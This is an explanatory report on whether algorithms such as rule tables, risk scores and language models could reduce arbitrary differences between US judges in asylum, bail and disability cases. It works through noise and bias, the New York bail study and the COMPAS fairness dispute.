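# Can algorithms reduce arbitrary differences between judges in asylum, bail and disability decisions?

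## How these decisions are made, and what counts as arbitrary variation

Judges in the United States decide very large numbers of cases about whether a foreigner may stay as a refugee, whether an arrested person goes home before trial, and whether a sick or injured worker receives a monthly benefit. A lottery or rota usually assigns cases to judges, but judges who do the same job in the same building grant asylum, release or benefits at very different rates. Researchers, officials and toolmakers disagree about whether algorithms could narrow these differences. Some hold that a formal tool can remove much of the variation because it gives the same answer on the same facts. Critics reply that such a tool replaces scattered errors with one error applied to everybody. Others argue that much of the variation is legitimate judgement, or that the statistics exaggerate it. The answer depends largely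 on what the judge does, which differs between the three settings more than the shared title suggests.

### Asylum

A migrant can win asylum by showing past persecution, or a "well-founded fear" of future persecution, for one of five reasons: race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership in a particular social group. Fleeing poverty or general violence does not qualify. The immigration judges who decide these cases are Justice Department employees, not members of the judicial branch, as García Hernández points out in *Supreme Court asylum decision burdens already overworked DOJ*. They work under policy directives that change with the administration.

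*Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (Auerbach and Sobel, 2026) describes two routes into court. Some people apply first to an asylum officer at the citizenship agency and go before a judge only if the officer turns them down. Others apply in court, as a defence against deportation. Either way, a person who goes to court receives a notice to appear, attends a preliminary hearing, and then has a merits hearing at which the judge takes the evidence.

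That evidence is mostly testimony about events in another country, plus whatever documents the applicant could bring out. *It's Nearly Impossible to Get Asylum in Chicago Immigration Court* (Fitzpatrick, Cardona-Maguigad and Chen) describes a gay Venezuelan man who testified that police officers had kidnapped and sexually assaulted him, then sworn revenge when he reported them. The judge did not believe that two officers and their victim had fitted on one motorcycle. He also found that the documents lacked crucial details and concluded that the officers had acted on a personal grudge. Another judge might have believed all of the man's account, but there is no way to know because only one judge heard the case.

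The losing side can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, also part of the Justice Department, and from there to a federal appeals court. A single Board member normally handles an appeal and may affirm without writing an opinion. A rule that took effect in March 2026 gives that member 90 days to decide once the record is complete. A federal judge struck down a part of the same rule that would have automatically dismissed every appeal unless a majority of the Board voted to hear it (Sury, 2026, *New BIA Procedural Rules*).

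Federal courts review these decisions only lightly. Dallas, in *Court unanimously sides with government in immigration dispute*, reports on a Salvadoran family who said that a hit man had shot two of the father's half-brothers and was pursuing the family too. An immigration judge turned them down, partly because they had escaped danger before by moving within El Salvador. In March 2026 the Supreme Court held that an appeals court may overturn such a finding only when the evidence would force any reasonable decision-maker to the opposite conclusion. In many cases the evidence would not force either result, so a grant or a denial would survive review, and appeals can do little to reduce differences between judges.

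### Bail

A bail hearing usually takes place within a day or two of arrest. A judge or magistrate can release the person on a promise to return, release them with conditions, require money as security or, in many places, detain them until trial. To decide, the judge must predict whether the person would miss court or commit a new crime if released. The details vary by state, and New York law has traditionally allowed judges to consider only the risk of flight.

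At a bail hearing, the judge typically has only the charge, the criminal history, any earlier missed court dates and a few minutes of argument to go on. In many courthouses judges take turns in bail court, so the time of the arrest largely determines who hears the case. A higher judge can review the order, but by then the defendant may have spent days or weeks in jail.

Bail decisions, unlike asylum decisions, can be partly checked against outcomes, because courts can see whether a released defendant comes back. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on court risk tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) give this as a reason for studying such tools first, since missed court dates and new offences are fairly clear benchmarks, while the legal correctness of an opinion is hard to measure. The check is only partial because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

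### Disability benefits

The Social Security Administration pays benefits to people who cannot work. Its *Basic definition of disability* requires an inability to do any substantial paid work because of a medical condition that will probably end in death or last at least twelve months. Decision-makers apply the definition in five steps, which the agency sets out in *Evaluation of disability in general* (2025):

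1. Is the claimant already doing substantial paid work? If so, the claim fails.
2. Is the impairment severe, and will it last long enough? If not, the claim fails.
3. Does it match or equal an entry in the agency's list of disabling conditions? If so, the claim succeeds.
4. Could the claimant still do their previous work? If so, the claim fails.
5. Could they adjust to other work, given their age, education and experience? If so, the claim fails. If not, it succeeds.

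Before step four, the decision-maker must decide what the claimant can still do despite the impairment, which the agency calls "residual functional capacity". For a warehouse worker with a bad back, this means judging how much he can lift and how long he can stand. Most of the judgement in a contested case goes into this finding.

Agency staff decide the claim first, and a different member of staff reconsiders it on request. The claim then goes to an administrative law judge, an agency official whom the rules protect from pressure to decide a particular case, or a set percentage of cases, a certain way. The claimant can testify, question witnesses and submit new evidence, and some files contain thousands of records. Under the agency's rules in *Assignment of Service Area Cases to Administrative Law Judges*, the chief judge of each hearing office is to assign cases in rotation, oldest first.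 A claimant who loses can appeal to the agency's Appeals Council, and then to a federal district court.

*Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025), from the SSA Office of the Inspector General, examined 24 judges from a national range of 6 to 95 percent of cases allowed. The Appeals Council had agreed with most of the 24 more than 70 percent of the time, and the auditors concluded that a high or low rate does not in itself indicate bad decisions. This level of agreement does not rule out arbitrary differences between judges, however, because the Council checks whether substantial evidence supports the decision and whether the judge made a legal error. On a mixed file, substantial evidence can support either a grant or a denial, so two judges could decide every such file in opposite ways and both pass review.

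### Noise, bias and the ways judges differ

The Inspector General's auditors interviewed 27 employees, and 12 said that different judges could reach different conclusions on the same case because they read the evidence differently. Unwanted variation between judgements of the same case is usually called noise. Bias is error in one direction, either for everyone or for one group.

Suppose that 60 of 100 disability claims deserve a grant, and that one judge would grant 75 of them and another 45. The judges' average is exactly right, but the outcome for at least 30 claimants depends on which judge they draw. This variation between judges is called noise. If both judges would instead grant the same 40 claims, all of them deserving, there would be no noise, but either judge would deny 20 people who qualify. This shared error is called bias, and comparing the two judges would not reveal it.

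Actual disability procedures can produce the second pattern. When medical facts alone do not settle a claim, the agency compares what the claimant can do with the requirements of existing jobs. The Congressional Research Service has reported that the agency was using occupational information last updated in 1991. If some of those jobs have since disappeared or become more demanding, all judges who rely on the data will lean towards denial.

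When judges deny nearly every asylum claim, they agree on most cases whether or not the denials are right. *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), by TRAC, a nonprofit that analyses government records, puts the grant rate in June 2026 at 5.5 percent. Two judges who each grant 5.5 percent of the same cases can disagree on at most 11 percent of them, which happens when they never grant asylum to the same person.

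Noise also comes in different forms, and a remedy for one may not reduce another. Two bail judges might rank the same 100 defendants in the same order, from safest to riskiest, but one releases the safest 80 and the other the safest 50. They differ only in severity, so a shared cut-off would make their decisions match. Two other judges might each release 50 of the defendants but choose different people, because one worries about missed court dates and the other about violent charges. They rank the cases differently, so telling either to be more lenient or stricter would not help. A single judge may also vary from day to day, releasing a defendant on Tuesday morning whom the same judge would have held at the end of a long Friday.

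The gap in grant rates is the difference between the shares of cases that two judges decide in the applicant's favour. The disagreement rate is the share of cases they would decide differently if both heard them. It is at least as large as the gap and can be much larger. In an example from Auerbach and Sobel, two judges who each grant half their cases may always agree, never agree, or agree half the time if their decisions are independent. In general, if the judges grant shares *p* and *q* of the same cases, the disagreement rate can lie anywhere from |*p* − *q*| up to the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*. For bail judges who release 80 and 50 percent, that range is 30 to 70 percent.

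Whether a difference between judges is arbitrary is partly a legal question. One immigration judge may insist on documents while another accepts detailed, credible testimony without them. If the law prefers one approach, the difference is arbitrary. If the law deliberately leaves the choice to the judge, some people would call the difference independence and see nothing to fix. Either way, the applicant's chances depend on which judge hears the case. No one defends variation that depends on the judge's mood or the time of day.

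### What random assignment lets an outsider detect

Comparing two judges' raw grant rates proves very little, because judges who think exactly alike can have different rates if they hear different kinds of cases. One judge may hear mostly detained people without lawyers. A disability judge may sit where heavy industry produces physical injuries, which hearing-office staff describe as easier to prove.

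If a clerk or computer assigns cases at random, each judge receives a random sample from the same pool, with about the same share of strong claims, weak claims, good lawyers and bad ones. The samples are also similar in ways that no database records, such as how convincing the witnesses sound. Over enough cases, any remaining difference in grant rates must therefore come from the judges rather than their caseloads. A strict rota works nearly as well, provided that nobody can time a filing to get a preferred judge.

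Comparing judges' grant rates requires enough cases, because luck alone can produce large gaps in small samples. Suppose two identical judges each decide 200 cases and grant each one with probability one half. The standard error of the gap between their rates is the square root of (0.25/200 + 0.25/200), or 5 percentage points, so luck will usually produce a gap of no more than about 10 points. With 25 cases each, the standard error is 14 points. Luck also produces larger gaps when the comparison is between the most extreme judges. In a court of twenty identical judges with 200 cases each, the highest and lowest rates would typically be about 13 points apart by luck alone.

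Cases are also not assigned purely at random. Auerbach and Sobel note that some immigration judges are more likely to receive certain cases, such as those involving minors, and that judges who served in different years could not have received the same case. In 28.7 percent of the asylum cases they studied, different judges presided over the first and last proceedings. In disability offices, a case that the Appeals Council sends back generally returns to the judge who decided it, and a claimant who withdraws and refiles usually gets the same judge. A bail judge who always sits on Mondays sees the weekend's arrests. It therefore makes sense to compare judges who could have received the same case, in the same court at the same time.

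If cases are assigned to judges perfectly at random, researchers can measure differences in severity directly. They can detect differences in how judges rank cases only by splitting the cases by type and finding, for example, that one judge is more lenient than a colleague with Chinese applicants but stricter with Colombians. Day-to-day variation is even harder to detect because no judge decides the same case twice, so researchers have to look for effects of things that should not matter. Random assignment also doesn't show which judge is right.

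### Decision aids, from rule tables to language models

A decision aid is any formal procedure that informs or constrains a human decision. The most rigid sort is a rule table, such as the medical-vocational guidelines, or "grids", that disability judges use. The Social Security Administration (2024) says it published them in 1979 to make decisions at step five more consistent. The judge looks up the claimant's remaining capacity, age, education and work experience, and the matching rule gives the answer. For example, a 52-year-old who can manage only sedentary work and has an ordinary high-school education and a history of unskilled jobs is disabled under the grids, while a 40-year-old with the same limits and background is not. Every judge who enters the same facts gets the same answer, but judges must still decide whether a claimant can manage only sedentary work, and they can disagree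 about that as much as before.

A risk score is less binding, because the judge may give it whatever weight seems right. It is a number or category, computed from recorded facts, for how likely a person is to do something. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely known bail tool, uses nine factors drawn from age, the current charge and criminal history. Its score for missed court dates can be worked out by hand. A defendant with a pending charge (one point), a prior conviction (one point) and a single missed court date in the past two years (two points) has four points, which convert to a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

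Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that most risk tools in use appear to rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning, in which a computer fits a flexible model to past data. The weights in the Public Safety Assessment, for example, seem to come from a standard regression, rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one working example of advanced machine learning in crime risk assessment, used by Pennsylvania's parole board.

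Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also explain why a score might reduce noise but lose relevant information. The tool's prediction is a function of the recorded facts alone, *f*(X). The judge's is *g*(X, U, ε), where U stands for relevant things that the database lacks, such as signs of remorse, and ε for irrelevant influences such as fatigue. A tool excludes both ε and U. Its usefulness is also limited by the quality of its target, the recorded quantity that it predicts. Re-arrest, for instance, depends on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

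A recommendation turns the score into a proposed action, such as release, release with monthly check-ins, or detention. Someone has to decide which scores lead to which action, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that this is a choice about values that data cannot settle. Two counties could use the same score and make opposite recommendations for the same defendant. The judge makes the final decision, and a decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override. If judges override recommendations freely, even a perfectly consistent tool may change their decisions very little.

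Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the least structured kind of aid. A judge or clerk can give one the whole file, including testimony that a point scale leaves out, and ask for a summary, a prediction or a draft ruling. In principle, this recovers some of U. Unlike a point scale, though, a language model has no fixed list of inputs or published table of weights, and its answer can change with the wording of the request or, on some settings, between two identical requests.

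## The case that algorithms can remove arbitrary variation

Most of the case for algorithms concerns formulas that are simpler than language models and always give the same answer for the same facts. Its best-known statement is *Noise* (2021), a book for general readers by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They argue that professionals in many fields reach different conclusions about the same case, and that this does far more damage than most institutions realise. In his talk *Algorithms Eliminate Noise (and That Is Very Good)*, Sunstein asks the audience to imagine a judge who decides one way in the morning and another in the afternoon. He treats that judge's inconsistency and unwanted differences between colleagues as the same problem.

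Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, extends the argument to government agencies, which include those that decide asylum and disability claims. He expects algorithms to remove noise, because a formula's results don't vary with mood or from one official to another. He also thinks they can reduce bias, because they rely on statistical predictors instead of mental shortcuts. He concedes that a formula can reproduce discrimination if its inputs or its target reflect discrimination, but thinks a properly built one could do a lot to reduce it.

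The case for algorithms is conditional, and its supporters usually say so. According to The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), Sunstein wants officials to weigh costs and benefits, and to favour algorithms where people are likely to err and the algorithm is less likely to. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), the legal scholars Coglianese and Lai argue that algorithms should be compared with the human decision-makers an agency actually has, since no perfect alternative is available.

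That comparison matters because the tools are not very accurate. Researchers often measure accuracy as the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to miss court or reoffend than to one who does not. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. A review of six pretrial tools, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found values from 0.64 to 0.73. The case for using these tools is that judges may make more mistakes than they do.

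### Why noise adds to error

Noise does harm even when the mistakes of harsh and lenient judges balance in a court's statistics. A man whom one judge wrongly jails gains nothing when another judge wrongly releases somebody else. Both decisions are errors, and a sensible measure of error should count both. The standard measure is the mean squared error, which can be split algebraically into bias and noise.

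Let *t* be the right answer in a case, such as the true probability that a defendant will miss court. Several judges could have drawn the case, and each would give an estimate. Write each estimate as *t* + *b* + *e*, where *b* is the average error of all the judges and *e* is the amount by which this judge departs from the average. The judge's error is then *b* + *e*, and its square is

*b*² + 2*be* + *e*².

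Now average over the judges. The departures *e* sum to zero by definition, so the middle term disappears, leaving

mean squared error = *b*² + average of *e*² = bias² + noise².

Noise here is the standard deviation of the judges' estimates, a measure of how widely they scatter around their own average.

Suppose a defendant's true risk is 30 percent and four judges estimate it at 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent. Their errors are −10, 0, 10 and 20 points, so the mean squared error is 600/4, or 150. The average estimate is 35 percent, so the bias is 5 points and its square is 25. The estimates lie 15, 5, 5 and 15 points from that average, so the squared noise is 500/4, or 125. The squared bias and squared noise add up to 150, and noise accounts for five-sixths of the total.

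A formula that always gave 35 would keep the judges' bias and remove their noise, cutting the error from 150 to 25. A formula that always gave 42 would also have a lower error than the judges. Its bias would be 12 points, more than twice theirs, but its error would be 12², or 144. At 43 the error would be 169, higher than the judges'. Removing noise therefore lowers total error as long as squared bias grows by less than squared noise falls. This is why supporters of algorithms can accept crude formulas. Where judges vary widely, a formula can be less accurate than the average of their opinions and still be more accurate, on average, than the single judge who decides a defendant's case.

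By the same arithmetic, an algorithm can increase error where judges already agree. If all four judges had answered 35, the formula that answers 42 would have raised the error from 25 to 144. Anyone using the equation to argue for a tool therefore needs to know how noisy the judges are and have some idea of the tool's bias. Noise is in principle easier to measure than bias, because it depends only on how far apart the judges' answers are, while measuring bias requires knowing *t*.

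Bias in individual judges can produce noise across a court. A reviewer of the book in the Los Angeles Review of Books gives as an example of bias a judge who grants parole in 5 percent of cases while another grants it in 95 percent of the same cases. Each judge leans in one direction, but a prisoner's chance of parole depends on which of them hears the case, so their leanings are part of *e* in the equation.

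Second, the bias in the equation is the shared error on a single case. If a formula scores young defendants 10 points too high and older ones 10 points too low, its average error is zero when the groups are the same size. But it is wrong by 10 points about every defendant, and each case adds 100 to the squared error.

Third, judges mostly have to say yes or no, which makes noise harder to remove cleanly. Suppose seven out of ten judges would release a defendant who ought to go home, so the chance of a wrong decision is 30 percent. A uniform rule would either always release him or always jail him, so it would be right every time or wrong every time. Consistency reduces errors here only if the rule settles on the right answer, which a rule that followed the majority would do whenever most judges were right.

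Squared error also treats mistakes in both directions alike. Someone who thinks it worse to jail a harmless person than to release one who misses court would want a different measure, and might prefer lenient but inconsistent judges to a strict, consistent formula. In the equation, noise adds to the error, but how much that matters compared with a bias towards jailing depends on how one values the two mistakes.

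### The New York bail study

The equation doesn't establish whether any real algorithm beats real judges. The most influential evidence that one could comes from New York City. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' bail decisions there with the predictions of a machine-learning model. The paper studied bail because the decision depends heavily on a prediction, and because judges make it millions of times a year, which generates a lot of data.

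The model consisted of many small decision trees built in sequence, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. It used records of the current charge and the defendant's criminal history and age to predict what the defendant would do if released. New York law required judges to consider only flight risk, so the "crime" in the main results is mostly failure to appear in court, not offenses such as robbery.

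A full test of the model would check whether the people it rated as risky missed court, and what would have happened if the court had jailed them and released safer people instead. The second part is impossible, because outcomes are visible only for the people the judge released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, makes the more general point that the data for judging a new system come from the same decisions the system is meant to improve.

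Released defendants can be a poor guide to how jailed defendants with the same recorded facts would have behaved, because judges may see things that the records leave out. Suppose two men have the same age, charge and criminal record. One has a sister in the courtroom who promises to drive him to every hearing, and the other has told the arresting officer that he is leaving the state. A sensible judge releases the first, who turns up for his hearings, and jails the second. The database doesn't record what set them apart. A researcher who used the first man's good behaviour to predict the second's would conclude that the judge had jailed the second man unnecessarily, and would credit an algorithm for recommending his release.

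Kleinberg and colleagues got around much of this because New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random and some judges were much more lenient than others. In a made-up example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70 of another 100. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable.

1. Start with the lenient judge's 90 released defendants. The court knows how every one of them behaved.
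2. Have the algorithm jail 20 more of them, taking the ones with the highest predicted risk. This leaves 70 released, as many as the strict judge released.
3. Count the missed court dates among the algorithm's 70 and among the strict judge's 70.

The comparison requires no guesses about outcomes, because everyone the algorithm releases was in fact released. It does assume that the lenient judge was no better than the strict one at reading unrecorded signs when choosing the first ten people to jail. It can show what would happen if an algorithm jailed some of the people a lenient judge released, but not what would happen if it released people whom even the most lenient judges jailed. The researchers had to make assumptions about those defendants, and they ran the simulation under several of them to see how much the results depended on unrecorded facts.

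The study also found that strict judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of predicted risk, including many whom the model rated as safe. If strict judges had only drawn the line at a lower level of risk, the extra people they jailed would have been the riskiest of those whom lenient judges release. According to Sunstein's account of the study in *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023), the strictest judges could have jailed the same number of people and obtained a 75.8 percent larger reduction in crime, or kept their existing reduction in crime while jailing only 48.2 percent as many.

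Noise may explain some of this pattern, with strict judges adding people to the jail almost haphazardly. Mullainathan, one of the study's five authors, has since co-written a paper that cites *Noise* and describes judges who treat the same type of defendant very differently and who vary from day to day. But strict judges would also appear to pick people from all over the model's scale if every judge ranked defendants in the same order and that order differed from the model's. In that case, the judges would all be making the same mistake or pursuing a shared aim that was not built into the model.

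The study contains good evidence that judges share a mistake. They release fewer people as predicted risk rises, but the decline levels off near the top, so they treat the riskiest defendants much like considerably safer ones. The mistakes depend on the current charge. Judges tend to release high-risk defendants facing minor charges and jail low-risk defendants facing serious ones. Sunstein (2023), in *The Use of Algorithms in Society*, calls this Current Offense Bias and pairs it with Mugshot Bias, the influence of a defendant's face on the judge's decision. In the error equation, these are biases because judges in general share them, and correcting them would improve decisions even in a court where every judge already agreed.

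Sunstein's explanation of the algorithm's success, that "it is less biased, and it is not at all noisy", therefore describes two separate gains. The New York results show that the combined gain is large, but not how much comes from each. This limits their use as evidence about arbitrary differences between judges, because a city could get most of the benefit by teaching all its judges to pay less attention to the current charge, and the differences between lenient and strict judges might hardly change.

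### What the simulated gains mean

Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that if the court kept jailing the same share of defendants but let the model choose them, crime would fall by up to 24.7 percent. If the court instead kept the crime rate the same, it could jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people. A city could also choose something in between, but it could not get both reductions in full. All categories of crime fell in the simulations, including violent crime, and they found that the model could achieve its gains while also reducing racial disparities.

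These figures come from a simulation in which the model replaces the judge, jailing every defendant above the cut-off and releasing every defendant below it. No court has tried this. Courts have instead given judges a score or a recommendation and let them decide, and studies of that arrangement have found modest effects or none. The 24.7 percent is better understood as a rough upper limit on what the model's advice could achieve if judges followed it completely.

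Comparing the model with judges is also difficult because judges may have other aims, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the omitted payoff problem. A judge who releases a risky defendant may have misjudged the risk, or may have judged it correctly but thought the defendant would lose his job if jailed. New York's narrow law reduces the problem, and Kleinberg and colleagues found that their results held even if judges gave weight to employment or marital status. But judges can also have reasons that are harder to list and test in this way.

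The economist Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same New York data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what judges want. Preferences can easily explain why a judge is lenient towards everybody, but it is harder to explain by preference why a judge releases riskier people and jails safer ones in otherwise comparable cases, so this sort of pattern reveals a mistake. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports his estimate that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics. The other judges may also be making mistakes, but their preferences could explain those decisions too.

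Rambachan's results support a narrower policy than full replacement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that an algorithm did better than judges when it took over only the decisions in which judges made systematic mistakes. When it took over every decision, whether it did better depended on how one weighed unnecessary jailing against missed court dates. This weakens the most ambitious version of the case for algorithms, since under the narrower policy judges would still differ in the decisions they kept. It does not undermine the claim that many judges misread risk in ways a model can detect.

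One good model doesn't show that others are good. Kleinberg and colleagues built theirs for research, and the tools courts use are mostly much simpler. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, compared judges' own decisions with the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor bail tool. The judges could choose between release on a signature, a small cash bond and a large one. The tool's recommendations misclassified more defendants than the unaided judges did and raised more false alarms about new crimes. They were also harsher than necessary in requiring cash. The tool was presumably more consistent than the judges, so in terms of the error equation, the lost information and added bias outweighed the reduction in noise.

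### Why a copy of the judges can beat the judges

In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. Its choices would have led to less crime than the judges' own, even though it was given no data on who came back to court and could only imitate the judges.

Algorithms can reduce arbitrary variation by averaging. Any single decision combines a tendency that judges share with things peculiar to the judge and the day, such as a dislike of drunk drivers or a long list of cases before lunch. When a model is trained on thousands of decisions about similar defendants, these peculiarities mostly cancel out, leaving something like the court's collective opinion. The model can then apply that opinion to every case, unaffected by fatigue. Judges may also be easier to imitate than they think. In Dhami and Ayton's (2001)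 experiment on bail decisions, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a simple rule using two factors best predicted the decisions of 75.5 percent of participants.

Suppose a court sees 100 defendants and releases 70. Half of the defendants have a 10 percent chance of missing court, and the other half have a 40 percent chance. The judges have a general idea of who is safer, so they release 40 of the safer group and 30 of the riskier one, but their choices within each group depend only on moods and quirks. The court should expect 4 missed dates from the safer group and 12 from the riskier one, or 16 in total.

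A model trained on these decisions estimates that judges release 80 percent of the safer group and 60 percent of the riskier one. If 70 people are to be released, ranking defendants by those percentages means releasing all 50 safer defendants and 20 riskier ones. The expected number of missed dates falls to 13, with 5 from the safer group and 8 from the riskier one. The improvement comes entirely from applying the judges' collective knowledge in every case, which the judges themselves do only some of the time.

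Suppose instead that the safer defendants tend to face more serious charges, and that this misleads all the judges. They release 30 safer defendants and 40 riskier ones, and the court should expect 19 missed dates. The model learns this preference as accurately as it learned the other, so it releases all 50 riskier defendants and only 20 safer ones, which raises the expected number of missed dates to 22.

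| Expected missed court dates, with 70 of 100 released | Judges | Model that copies them |
|---|---|---|
| Judges tend to favour the safer group | 16 | 13 |
| Judges tend to favour the riskier group | 19 | 22 |

Copying therefore strengthens whatever tendency the judges share, right or wrong. A shared error such as Current Offense Bias survives the averaging because no opposite errors cancel it. In the second version of the court, the judges' noise did some good, because it sometimes led them to release a safe defendant whom the common opinion would have jailed. Averaging also discards useful information. If one judge notices that a defendant's sister has come to court and another does not, the model has no record of the sister, so the first judge's insight is averaged out along with the judges' quirks.

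Because the copy outperformed the real judges in New York, their collective view of risk must have been mostly sound, and their individual departures from it must have done more harm than good. This is the study's best evidence that noise, as distinct from shared bias, made decisions worse. Both models improved on the judges, but only the one trained on defendants' behaviour could reveal that judges give too much weight to the current charge.

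For asylum and disability cases, developers would probably have to train a tool on past decisions. An asylum file has no equivalent of a missed court date in a bail case, because the immigration court doesn't learn what happens to most people it sends home and never learns what would have happened to those it allowed to stay. Disability claims are only somewhat better, because whether the person was able to work is itself the disputed question. If judges broadly agree about which claims are strong and differ mainly because of individual quirks, a tool trained on their decisions could make future decisions both more consistent and more accurate.

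An algorithm's recommendations would depend heavily on the decisions used to train it. A model trained on the asylum rulings of June 2026, when judges granted 5.5 percent of claims, and set to recommend what most judges would do, would recommend denial in nearly every case, including many that some judges now grant. If judges followed it, the differences between them would almost disappear, but they would also deny most of the claims that are still being granted.

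## The case that algorithms apply one bias to every case

Critics of decision aids would call a court that denied nearly every asylum claim a disaster, however consistent it was. Most of these critics accept that judges vary, but they doubt that a formula's bias is small, and they worry that nobody will notice it once a whole court uses the formula. People often spot unfairness when two officials treat similar applicants differently, and that clue disappears when all officials use the same tool.

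### Predicting arrests instead of crime

No database lists every crime people commit, so developers who want to predict new crimes usually train their tools on the closest available measure, new arrests.

Suppose that 30 percent of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new offence. Police patrol the first heavily and catch two-thirds of the offenders, but they catch only one-third in the second. The re-arrest rates are then 20 and 10 percent. A tool trained on these records will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, either directly or through facts associated with living there. It would look accurate when tested against next year's arrests, because the same patrols would produce them.

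*How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness*, by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), applies this argument to bail tools in use. It also cites a 2018 survey in which more than 80 percent of public defenders said such tools worsened racial disparities. Defenders see many bail hearings, but their opinion is weaker evidence than a comparison of outcomes before and after a court adopts a tool.

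Toolmakers can choose a target that depends less on policing. Courts record missed court dates themselves, so police patrols don't affect the count directly. Arrests for serious violence are also less sensitive to patrols, because victims often report the crime. Such targets also make it possible to detect bias in the inputs. For example, a pending charge adds a point to the Public Safety Assessment's score for missed court dates, and a man on a heavily patrolled street is more likely to have a pending charge. If that point exaggerates his risk, people like him will turn up to court more often than their scores predict, and comparing scores with attendance by neighbourhood will reveal the difference. The same check could miss the problem entirely if the target were re-arrest. But courts have to run the check, and HRDAG reports that they rarely test tools on their own defendants.

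A missed court date looks the same on the record whether a man fled to another state or his bus was late. The Bail Project, in *Are Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Setting the Stage for AI Judges?*, says that its clients return for more than 90 percent of their court dates without any of their own money at stake, and recommends court reminders and stable housing over risk scores. The Bail Project is a campaign group, and its clients may not be typical. But if a reminder would have brought a man to court, his risk score partly reflects the court's failure to send one.

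The best reply is that judges use the same arrest records and nobody can inspect how, whereas a tool has a written target that outsiders can criticise and officials can change. This is a good reason to prefer a tool if all judges trust arrest records too much. It is a weaker reason if some judges already discount a string of minor arrests from a heavily patrolled area, because a shared tool would give those arrests the same weight in every courtroom.

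### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores people's risk from 1 to 10. Its maker, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), publishes little about how it works, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a simple weighted sum. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the next two years, counting a score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

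| ProPublica's Broward County data | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Re-arrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not re-arrested, share labelled higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those re-arrested, share labelled lower risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those labelled higher risk, share re-arrested | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Among people whom police did not arrest again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Among those whom police did arrest again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been labelled low risk.

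Northpointe replied with the kind of comparison in the last row. A judge who looks at a score doesn't know whether the person will reoffend, so the judge needs to know that the label means the same thing for everyone. On ProPublica's own data it roughly did, at 63 and 59 percent. Northpointe said the error rates ProPublica found differed because the two groups' re-arrest rates differed.

The economist Matias Barenstein found in 2019 that ProPublica had also mistakenly kept too many re-arrested people in its two-year sample, which raised the overall re-arrest rate from about 36 percent to 45 percent. Correcting this lowers the figures in the first and last rows but hardly changes the error rates in the middle two rows, which are the basis for ProPublica's accusation.

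### Why both sides could be right

A score is calibrated if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whichever group they belong to. Northpointe was defending something close to calibration, and ProPublica wanted equal error rates. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool can't provide both.

Suppose a county has two groups of 100 defendants, and 50 people in Group A and 40 in Group B will be re-arrested. A perfectly calibrated tool labels each defendant high risk or low risk. In both groups, 60 percent of the high-risk people and 20 percent of the low-risk people will be re-arrested. These rates are possible only if the tool labels 75 people in Group A and 50 in Group B high risk.

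| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 75 (45 re-arrested, 30 not) | 50 (30 re-arrested, 20 not) |
| Labelled low risk | 25 (5 re-arrested, 20 not) | 50 (10 re-arrested, 40 not) |
| False alarms, as a share of those not re-arrested | 30 of 50, or 60% | 20 of 60, or 33% |
| Misses, as a share of those re-arrested | 5 of 50, or 10% | 10 of 40, or 25% |

The tool treats people with the same label alike and does not use group membership. Yet a harmless person in Group A is almost twice as likely to get the high-risk label as a harmless person in Group B. A larger share of Group A has records that look risky, so a larger share gets the high-risk label, including a larger share of those who would have stayed out of trouble.

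The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova derived the general rule in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *m* the share of those reoffenders whom the tool misses, and *v* the share of high-risk labels that turn out to be right. In a group of *N* people, the tool correctly flags *Np*(1 − *m*). For every correct flag there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who don't reoffend gives

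false alarm rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × (1 − *m*).

For Group A this is 1 × 2/3 × 0.9, or 60 percent, as in the table. If two groups have the same *v* and *m* but a different *p*, their false alarm rates must differ, unless the tool makes no false alarms or never flags a reoffender. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores with many levels. They found only two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal reoffending rates. Two of the three also worked on the New York bail study.

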